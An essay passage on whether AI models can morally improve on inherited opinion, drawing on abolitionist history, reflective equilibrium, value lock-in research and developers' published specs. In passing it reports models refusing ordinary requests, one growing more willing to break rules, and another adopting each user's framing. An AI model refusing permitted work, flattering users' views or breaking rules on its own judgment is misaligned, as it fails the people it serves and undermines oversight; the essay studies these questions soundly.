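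They could not simply leave post-training out, though. In the same essay, Lazar describes an experiment with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury on whether models have consistent preferences. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, each clearly better than the last, and had models choose between these and a fixed alternative. A model with settled preferences should pick the statement more often as it improves. GLM 4.5 Base, which had only pretraining, scored about 10 per cent for consistency, while the best post-trained models scored between 70 and 80 per cent. Lazar suspects that a pretrained model is a mixture of countless possible characters, and that post-training brings one of them forward. If so, the mixture contains plenty of dissenting opinions but nobody who holds them. Reformers have to hold an unusual view steadily, and current post-training seems to make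 models steadier but also more conventional in their views.

Changing what a model studies may matter less than changing what it is rewarded for. *Consistency Is Not Validity* trained one version of its model on dilemmas from nineteenth-century literature and another on artificial dilemmas. Both versions argued in much the same prescriptive style because the same kind of automated judge had rewarded them. Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in automatic scoring. They collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, which many developers use to grade answers during training. The scores tracked human opinion less well when people liked the answers about equally or disagreed about them. A reward model that consistently prefers one of several equally good answers will train a model to drop the others. This could explain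 the sameness, but Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open.

Users and developers can also get more variety by asking for it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. On one measure of how many directions the answers spread in, this raised the total for all the models from 43.7 to 120.2. The most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, so much of the new variety may have been in the wording.

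For each answer to a moral question, Russo and colleagues drew a random selection of the values people tend to mention on that topic and told the model to reason from them. They report that this brought the models' verdicts 64.3 per cent closer to those of human commenters and made the values 13.1 per cent more diverse. Giving the model an age and a gender had not helped. Huang and colleagues found that four models picked the action that fitted an assigned value 88.7 per cent of the time, and did slightly worse when they were told to play a person who held that value.

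So one can run a thousand copies of a model with a thousand outlooks and let them argue, which would be more like a Quaker meeting than one model answering alone. This makes the objection from copying much weaker. But Russo and colleagues' method reproduces the spread of opinion that already exists on a forum, and in 1700 it would have produced many defenders of slavery and a few critics. The copies might still come up with something new by arguing, as people do, but someone would then have to recognise the better arguments.

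More dissent is not automatically better either. In the 1850s the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh rejected the prevailing American belief in free labour and argued that slavery was the best condition for workers in general, including white workers. He was at least as far from common opinion as most abolitionists were, and he reasoned no less independently. Grok 4's results are a smaller example of the same problem, because a model can become more willing to break rules without becoming any better at choosing which ones. A society can usually tolerate a Fitzhugh, since few people need to listen to him. A model with his confidence and a hundred million users would be much more dangerous. How we tell good dissent from bad depends on the standard by which the reformers were right.

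### Training for moral change

Some researchers have tried to train models to keep up with moral change, or even to anticipate it. Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym in 2024 because they worried about value lock-in, in which AI systems learn the moral mistakes of their time and then entrench them by influencing their users. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to further train two sizes of an existing model, Llama 3, on each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each period. They summarise each model's values in a list of 19 numbers.

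An AI system then passes through the nine centuries and learns from the stand-in's preferences at each step. It has to keep up with the changing values in one task and anticipate later ones in another. A third task lets the system influence the stand-in, and scores the system by whether the stand-in moves towards the values of later centuries.

The simplest method retrains the system on each century's preferences as they arrive. A more ambitious one extends the trend in a straight line, so if the strength of a preference has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, the next value should be 0.4. Extending the trend was better than simple retraining at anticipating later values, scoring 29.5 to 23.3, when the system was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It was worse, scoring 30.1 to 31.7, with another training method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Qiu and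 colleagues call the results exploratory, and it would be hard to conclude from them that forecasting works.

The stand-ins are also unconvincing as historical people. Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of modern text before any medieval text, and the researchers admit that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. More than 99 per cent of the documents are in English. A deeper problem is that the scoring treats later values as better. Qiu and colleagues deliberately made no assumption about which direction is progress, so a system that correctly predicted a change for the worse would get as much credit as one that predicted an improvement. ProgressGym could therefore reward Lay only for holding later values early, although he was also right.

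The follow-up work has gone further in describing lock-in than in preventing it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of *N* − 1 people and one AI adviser who are all trying to estimate some quantity. Each person makes observations, tells the adviser what they believe and hears the adviser's summary of what everybody believes. The adviser gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's belief a weight λ₂. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The adviser learns the inflated result and passes it on again. The researchers prove that if

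(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

the group's beliefs never settle on the truth, however many observations its members make. Otherwise they do. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

The proof assumes that people never talk to each other and never realise that the adviser is echoing them, though real people do both at least sometimes. In a simulation with 100 artificial agents, opinions on each of four controversial topics ended up close to one extreme.

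Qiu, He and colleagues also studied 837,989 real conversations between people and versions of ChatGPT. The variety of users' ideas about morality, politics or religion fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. It tended to turn downwards when a new version of the model arrived. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant. They describe this as early evidence and acknowledge that something else could have caused the drops.

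If they are right, conformity in models could also make human reformers rarer. Kenward and Sinclair predicted something similar, and the mathematics suggests how it might happen. The parity reply rests on the assumption that a population is varied enough to produce a reformer like Lay occasionally. If Lay had asked an adviser about slavery every morning and always heard the average opinion of Philadelphia, he might have needed to be even more stubborn than he was to keep opposing it.

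### What the developers want

Developers have begun to publish how they want their models to behave when the models' ethics differ from common opinion. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic hopes that people who create AI systems can help them "embody the best in humanity". In summary, its central aim for Claude's ethics is that Claude be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including where people are uncertain or disagree. The constitution goes quite far towards permitting dissent, since Anthropic does not want Claude's ethics to be limited by the company's own mistakes or by those of Claude's time and place. If Claude comes to see further than people do, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too.

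Anthropic is much stricter about actions. It wants Claude to have a strong default toward conventional, expected behavior, even when its ethical thinking reaches unusual conclusions. A conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share should make Claude suspect its own reasoning, however convincing it seems. Claude may decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but Anthropic wants it to put not undermining legitimate human oversight ahead of its other ethical commitments. This is closer to the approach of the early Quaker Woolman, who refused to write the second document and reasoned patiently with slaveholders, than to that of Lay, who brought a sword to the meeting.

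*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises OpenAI's guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, with faithfulness as the foundation. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that it sets and under human oversight, and ordinarily to treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. It also wants them to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, and is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. This gives a model room to interpret people's values intelligently, but less encouragement than Anthropic gives to reach moral views that people don't yet hold.

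Lazar blames GPT-5.4's refusals on OpenAI's earlier Model Spec, saying it "intentionally instructs the models to be toadies". The complaint may no longer apply, because the models in *Blind Refusal* came out months before the Spec's October revision. Published aims also explain only part of the results. Claude did well, as one would expect from its constitution, but so did Gemini, and Google has not published its approach to post-training.

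Some critics doubt that any written statement of values will be enough. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that training a system towards a fixed set of values will fail as systems become more capable and independent, partly because their own actions create situations no one foresaw when specifying the values. It accepts fixed values for limited tools that people monitor. Anthropic partly anticipates this objection by telling Claude not to treat its listed values as final. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, worries that traditional ethics fits the circumstances of the past too closely, which would make inherited values a poor guide to new situations.

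Anthropic's rule about widely shared values would not have stopped every reformer. Its examples of such values include support for fairness and opposition to exploitation and abuse, and Woolman appealed to values of that kind when he said that innocent children should not suffer for their parents' crimes. Fitzhugh's conclusion would have counted as a warning sign under the rule. Gompertz is a harder case because he thought a horse had more right to its own legs than any passenger did, and in 1824 almost everyone would have taken that as a sign that his reasoning had gone wrong.

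## By what standard the reformers were right

Most people today think the abolitionists were right about slavery, and that Gompertz was closer to the truth about horses than his neighbours were. But they learned to think so in societies that these reformers had helped to change. If slavery's defenders had won, Woolman might now be remembered as a well-meaning crank, or not at all. The parity reply assumes that the reformers improved on their culture. If the only evidence for this is that modern opinion agrees with them, the reply relies on existing moral opinion to show that people can improve on it.

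A critic of AI who thinks slavery was wrong has already granted the assumption. The worry still matters for the justification version of the objection, because people who can't say how they know Lay was right will also struggle to say how they could know a model was right.

### Judging the past by the present

The philosopher Hanno Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that social change has a bias towards moral improvement, so he has more reason than most to answer this worry. His first reply is that the worry applies to every subject. People who say mathematics has improved since 1600 are also using today's standards, and Sauer asks what other standards they could use.

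A navigator from 1600 would soon agree that modern charts are better, because they would get his ship to port, but a slave trader from 1700 would not so readily agree that abolition was better.

Sauer's second reply is that nobody chose between the old morality and the new one from outside. If a society of chess players woke up one day as poker players, it would be arbitrary for them to call chess inferior. But suppose chess had suited many players badly. They protested, and the society adopted a few rules from poker, then more. The new rules worked for more people, neighbouring societies copied some of them, and only a minority wanted the old game back. Sauer thinks moral change is a learning process like this one, which could not just as easily have gone the other way.

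However, slavery in the English colonies grew in a similar way. English law in 1600 made no provision for plantation slavery. In 1661, after some decades of experience, Barbados adopted a slave code that developed out of earlier rules, and Jamaica and South Carolina later copied much of it. So gradual growth and imitation can't show that a change was an improvement. The slave codes differ from the rules in Sauer's story because they worked for fewer people, if one counts the slaves. That comparison depends on counting everybody, and whether to do so was part of what slaveholders and abolitionists disagreed about.

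A better answer is that most of the reformers did not need modern standards. The Germantown signers argued from the Golden Rule and the wrongness of theft, and their opponents professed both. By the standards of Pennsylvania in 1688, buying a stolen man was already hard for a Quaker to justify. Sauer agrees with Moody-Adams that moral progress is more often a matter of better understanding or following existing values than of discovering new ones.

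But the slaveholders could also appeal to accepted standards. The Book of Leviticus lets the Israelites buy slaves from the nations around them, and the law protected property. When accepted beliefs conflict, people need some way to decide which to give up.

### Reflective equilibrium and an older version of the objection

The best-known method for doing this is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less credible on reflection, and repeats this until the principles and judgments agree.

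Norman Daniels gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2011). Many people start out thinking that age, like race, should make no difference to who gets medical treatment. Then they notice that everybody ages but nobody changes race. A rule that gives less treatment to the old, if a society applies it consistently, affects each person in turn, so it need not leave some people worse off than others over a whole life, as a rule that gives less to one race does. Some people are surprised to conclude that rationing by age might sometimes be acceptable. They have changed their minds using a belief about equality they already had and a fact they already knew.

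Rawls distinguished a narrow form of the method from a wide one. In the narrow form, a person only finds principles that fit their first judgments and smooths out the irregularities. In the wide form, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and anything relevant from psychology, economics and other subjects. Any belief may change, including the ones the person started with.

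The utilitarians R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt attacked this method in the 1970s with essentially the circularity objection, applied to people. They thought that moral intuitions probably come from upbringing, superstition and historical accident. Making such beliefs consistent does not make them true. In Daniels's summary, "coherent fictions are still only fictions". Brandt added that nobody had given any reason to think that a person's most firmly held beliefs are the most credible.

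Decades before people put moral questions to language models, philosophers were arguing about whether anyone could improve on inherited moral opinion by reasoning from it. A critic who thinks the circularity objection rules out moral insight in AI has to explain why it doesn't also rule out Rawls's method of moral reasoning.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the complaint in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone who firmly believes, on calm reflection, that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. This person could follow the method of reflective equilibrium without a mistake and still reach an unreasonable view. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the starting judgments must be reasonable in their own right, which the method alone cannot ensure.

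Defenders of the method have several replies, one of which is that its critics face the same problem. Brandt wanted to base morality on desires that had survived full exposure to facts and logic, but Daniels points out that the same society shapes people's desires too. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* adds that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any method has to appeal to human judgment somewhere. These replies show that everyone has the problem, but they don't solve it.

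A more helpful reply is that the process adds something to the beliefs a person starts with. In a newer *Reflective Equilibrium* entry for the same encyclopedia, Carl Knight argues that Brandt's objection mainly affects the narrow form, since in the wide form a person can learn where a prejudice came from and discount it. Knight compares the random killer to a scientist so committed to creationism that the scientific method never changes his mind. Most people would not count that against the method. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon says that we need not accept people's conclusions as justified just because they reached equilibrium carefully. We can look for the point where their reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision there.

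On these replies, Kelly and McGrath are still right that good results need some good starting points. This does little to weaken the parity reply, since slaveholding societies had many such starting points, including the principle Woolman used against hereditary slavery.

### Whether the replies cover a trained system

If Woolman could start from the judgments of colonial New Jersey and reach a better view, a model that had learned the same judgments would have starting points about as good as his. Kelly and McGrath's argument therefore gives no reason to trust the person but not the model. The reply about process, however, helps only a system that actually carries out the process.

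Narrow equilibrium is the part of the method closest to what training already does, since a network that fits its data well has smoothed out many irregularities. Wide equilibrium requires the system to take an unwelcome argument seriously and sometimes change its answer because of it. The system should also keep its answer when only the person asking has changed. The model in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which became more inclined to accept the user's framing, would reach one equilibrium with an abolitionist and another with a planter.

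People have a milder form of this weakness. Knight cites a study in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

Rawls also wanted to set aside judgments that people make without much confidence. Knight describes someone with far-right commitments who is faintly attracted to equality and liberty without having a clear idea of either. If this person discards the unconfident judgments first, nothing is left to challenge those commitments during reflection. Running a model at a very low temperature is a similar mistake, because it removes minority answers before anyone has compared the reasons for them.

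A critic may object that the method requires a person's own judgments, whereas a model has only borrowed ones. But Knight describes versions of the method that deliberately use other people's judgments. In one, the philosopher collects the public's verdicts on particular cases and tries to find principles that account for them. The public's verdicts have not been adjusted to fit the philosopher's favourite theory, as the philosopher's own may have been. A model could do this with the verdicts in its training text. It would have to avoid inventing a background theory merely to support a conclusion it had already reached. Daniels tries to prevent this by requiring background theories to have some independent support, but that requirement is hard to enforce on a system that can produce a plausible theory for almost any conclusion.

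### Why opinion changed

If people came to condemn slavery because slavery really is wrong, the reformers were right by a standard that doesn't depend on who won. Moral realists accept such a standard because they believe there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. In *The Concept of Moral Progress*, Albersmeier (2022) notes that realists often cite moral progress as support for their view but seldom spell out the argument, and names Michael Huemer as an exception.

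Sauer reports Huemer's argument that, over roughly 300 years, many societies turned against slavery, torture, racism and sexism, and towards democracy. Huemer thinks these changes all move towards what he calls liberalism, the view that people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and needless coercion is wrong. He argues that biological evolution is too slow to explain them. His explanation is that everyone starts out biased, but some people are a little less biased than their contemporaries, or better at recognising a bias as arbitrary. These people tend to become scholars, leaders and preachers, and they gradually persuade others. Huemer thinks liberalism is the correct view, and that societies have moved towards it because removing bias brings beliefs closer to the truth.

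This fits Benezet, whose books persuaded influential people, better than it fits Lay. Sauer objects more generally that reasoning alone doesn't explain why the change came when it did. People have long been able to reason, and some argued against bias long before 1700. Gregory's sermon was one such argument, and it started no movement. Sauer prefers a cultural explanation from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, which doesn't mention moral facts. Henrich argues that the medieval church's marriage rules weakened large kin groups, so people had to deal more with strangers and became more impartial towards them.

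It doesn't follow that the reformers lacked moral insight. Compulsory schooling explains why most adults can do long division, and long division still gives correct answers. Henrich's account weakens Huemer's evidence for moral facts, but it leaves open whether a more impartial person judges better.

Sauer also makes a version of Brandt's complaint. If people's original concern for their own group was worthless as evidence, it would still be worthless with the bias removed. But he also describes a kind of correction that needs no independent moral facts. People who value members of their own group for their ability to think and feel may learn that outsiders have this ability equally, which makes excluding them hard to justify. Benezet learned something like this from his pupils.

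Sauer's last objection is that moral views have not converged, because people never disagreed much about basic values. He thinks most moral quarrels are about facts or about how to apply shared values. This explains the disagreement over slavery fairly well, but it explains the disagreement over animals less well, because few people disputed the facts.

Historians have proposed explanations of abolition that give moral insight a much smaller role. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery helped start Britain's Industrial Revolution, and the new industrialists then turned against slavery because it no longer served their interests. Brown told Wiblin that Britain's French and Spanish competitors had suspected an economic motive since the nineteenth century. But from the 1960s, economic historians checked the figures and mostly rejected the cruder form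 of Williams's argument. Slavery was still flourishing in many British colonies when Parliament ended it. Barbados had become less profitable, but Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable.

David Brion Davis proposed a less direct connection in *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975). He accepted that the abolitionists were sincere, but argued that by treating slavery as the great evil, they unintentionally made low-paid factory work look free and fair, which suited employers. Thomas Haskell replied in 1985 that the connection lay in the habits people learned in the market. Long-distance trade, he argued, taught them to keep promises and think about the remote effects of their actions. They could then feel responsible for distant suffering that earlier generations had regretted but thought they could do nothing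 about. The Netherlands is a difficulty for Haskell's argument, because the Dutch had traded across the world since the early seventeenth century but produced only a weak movement against slavery.

If Haskell is right, the market helped people notice something, and their new view may well have been an improvement. If Davis is right, it also suited people to notice some things and not others. That would be a reason to ask what the abolitionists overlooked in the factories, but not to think they were wrong about the plantations. Even Williams's theory is mainly about why Parliament acted. Woolman had put his case to slaveholders decades earlier, and whether innocent children deserve punishment does not depend on Manchester's profits.

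Brown thinks abolition was unlikely. Once there was a movement, some legislation against slavery became far more probable, but he thinks the movement might easily never have begun, in which case slavery could have lasted into the twentieth century. He also rejects the suggestion that people naturally turn against slavery as they grow richer and better educated, since the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to it. Brown acknowledges that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise.

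If he is right, Huemer's argument is even weaker, because the pull of moral truth must be weak if the outcome depended so much on chance. Contingency also means that whether the reformers won or lost is poor evidence of whether they were right. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity was just as correct during the more than thirty years that biologists ignored it. If abolition had failed, someone could still have found Woolman's argument in an archive and followed it step by step.

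### Reformers who were mistaken

Emily Murphy led the Canadian campaign to have women count as "persons", and Nellie McClung was one of four women who joined her in the case. Both also supported Alberta's Sexual Sterilization Act of 1928, under which the province sterilised more than 2,800 people before repealing it in 1972. Like other eugenicists, they hoped to improve the population by controlling who had children. They were reformers on this subject too, because they rejected the common view that the state should leave such matters alone. Many of their opponents were Catholics defending a traditional doctrine. Murphy and McClung were ahead of their time on women's legal status but badly wrong about sterilisation, on which the traditional side was right.

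People rarely mention eugenicists when they talk about moral reformers, which makes dissent look more reliable than it is. Suppose 1,000 people in some century reject a prevailing moral view, and 50 of them are right. If later generations honour 40 of those 50 as reformers but remember only 10 of the other 950, four out of five famous dissenters will have been right, although only one in twenty of all the dissenters was.

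The capacity version of the objection still fails, because a single real improvement refutes it, but this matters a great deal for the justification version. A neighbour of Lay's didn't know which dissenters would later be judged right, just as someone who reads a surprising moral claim from a model doesn't know whether that claim will be.

### What a contemporary could check

The neighbour could still examine the argument. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in the case of a young woman, Carrie Buck. Officials had labelled Buck, her mother and her baby daughter "feeble-minded". The table compares what people could check in that case, in Clarkson's campaign against the slave trade, and in a model's argument today.

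| What to check | Clarkson's campaign | The case for sterilising Carrie Buck | A model's moral argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Relied on principles that his opponents professed | Compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination, which takes far less from a person | Readers can look for contradictions, and can repeat the question in many forms |
| Facts | Cited witnesses whose books readers could find | Relied on shaky claims about heredity; the daughter later made her school's honour roll | Readers can look up each claim, and need to, because models sometimes invent sources |
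| Testimony | Cugoano and Equiano soon published their own accounts | Buck's lawyer called no witnesses on her behalf | The model has no experience of its own to report, but readers can ask the people affected |
| Objections | Used crew lists to answer the claim that the trade trained sailors, by showing how many it killed | Buck's lawyer barely challenged the state's experts | The model can write objections and answer them, but may miss the same things in both roles |

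These checks don't depend on hindsight. A careful person in 1927 could have used them to find most of what was wrong with the case against Buck, but they took effort, and the Supreme Court didn't make them.

Several checks together are much better than one. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 surprising moral claims are right, and that a check passes 90 per cent of the right ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. After one check, 90 right and 990 wrong claims remain, so a claim that passes is still probably wrong. After a second check of the same quality, 81 right and 99 wrong claims remain. After a third, about 73 right and 10 wrong remain, so a claim that passes all three has about an 88 per cent chance of being right.

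The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. Checks of the facts, the logic and the testimony are fairly independent, because a person can lie about a voyage and still reason correctly. Three similar models asked to judge an argument are likely to make the same mistakes, so their judgments are less independent.

In one respect a model is easier to check than a reformer. Nobody could ask Woolman the same question a thousand times, change the order of the cases, or find out what he would have thought if he had grown up in Barbados. Researchers can do all of this with a model, at least approximately, and could learn whether its conclusion depends on the reasons it gives. But a model can produce thousands of arguments in a day, more than people have time to check properly, whereas Woolman's neighbours had thirty years to consider one.

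The checks also work less well when a disagreement is about how much something counts. The schoolmaster could not have learned from any document how to weigh a boy's pain against discipline. Sauer suggests that people need not be certain in advance that a change is progress, because they can try it on a small scale, extend it if it works, and go back if it doesn't. A school could stop caning for a year and see what happened. He adds that people mostly work on ideas that have a real chance of being good, but the history of eugenics makes this hard to accept. Trials are also poorly suited to changes that people can't reverse, such as sterilisation.

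### Letting better reasoners judge

When a model's argument is too hard for people to check, they might use other AI systems to check it. Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to do this.

The first is an "escalating ladder" of evaluators. Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on the ability people usually have to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Most philosophers can tell that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, though few could have written it. Developers could also build several ladders and place more trust in the conclusions common to all of them.

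Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ability to recognise better work might run out at some level. A perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might also argue equally well and never agree. Small errors could build up too: if each generation had a 95 per cent chance of judging the next one soundly, the chance of ten in a row doing so would be only about 60 per cent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* suggests that rewarding the quality of moral argument can make a model worse in other ways.

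The first generation of graders matters most because every later generation inherits its idea of good reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog wants these graders to ignore conclusions as far as possible, but allows that a sufficiently wrong answer is evidence of bad reasoning, as when somebody concludes that the Earth is flat. In 1700 many educated Europeans would have thought the view of slavery that Lay later held was that wrong. If the first graders on every ladder made the same mistake, agreement between ladders would not reveal it.

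The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable AI systems to reason in different ways. One might rely more on intuitions about cases and another more on general principles, and they might also trade off simplicity against fit to the data differently. Developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. People would then trust the most successful systems on questions that nobody can check.

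An advantage of this test is that success doesn't depend on anyone's moral opinions. It would favour useful habits, such as asking, as Clarkson did, whether a witness had a motive to lie. But two systems could give the same answers to every question in physics and still disagree about how much a horse's pain matters, and no result in physics could show which was right. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that very capable systems would at least start from better intuitions, because they would lack common human biases.

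The history of eugenics shows that someone can be outstanding at checkable questions and still give some people's interests far too little weight. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, two founders of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists. A test of skill on checkable questions in 1910 would have ranked Galton and Pearson very high. Three examples prove little about scientists in general, and better science eventually corrected the factual part of these men's mistake.

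Developers could add moral questions to Shulman's test. They could train the competing systems only on text from before the Quaker debates and see which ways of reasoning led to the conclusion that slavery is wrong. This would reintroduce hindsight, because the testers would mark the answers by what they now believe. They could reduce this problem by also marking the argument on whether a reader of the time would have had to accept its premises. They would also need to include questions like eugenics, on which the dissenters were wrong, or a system that rejected every common opinion would get full marks.
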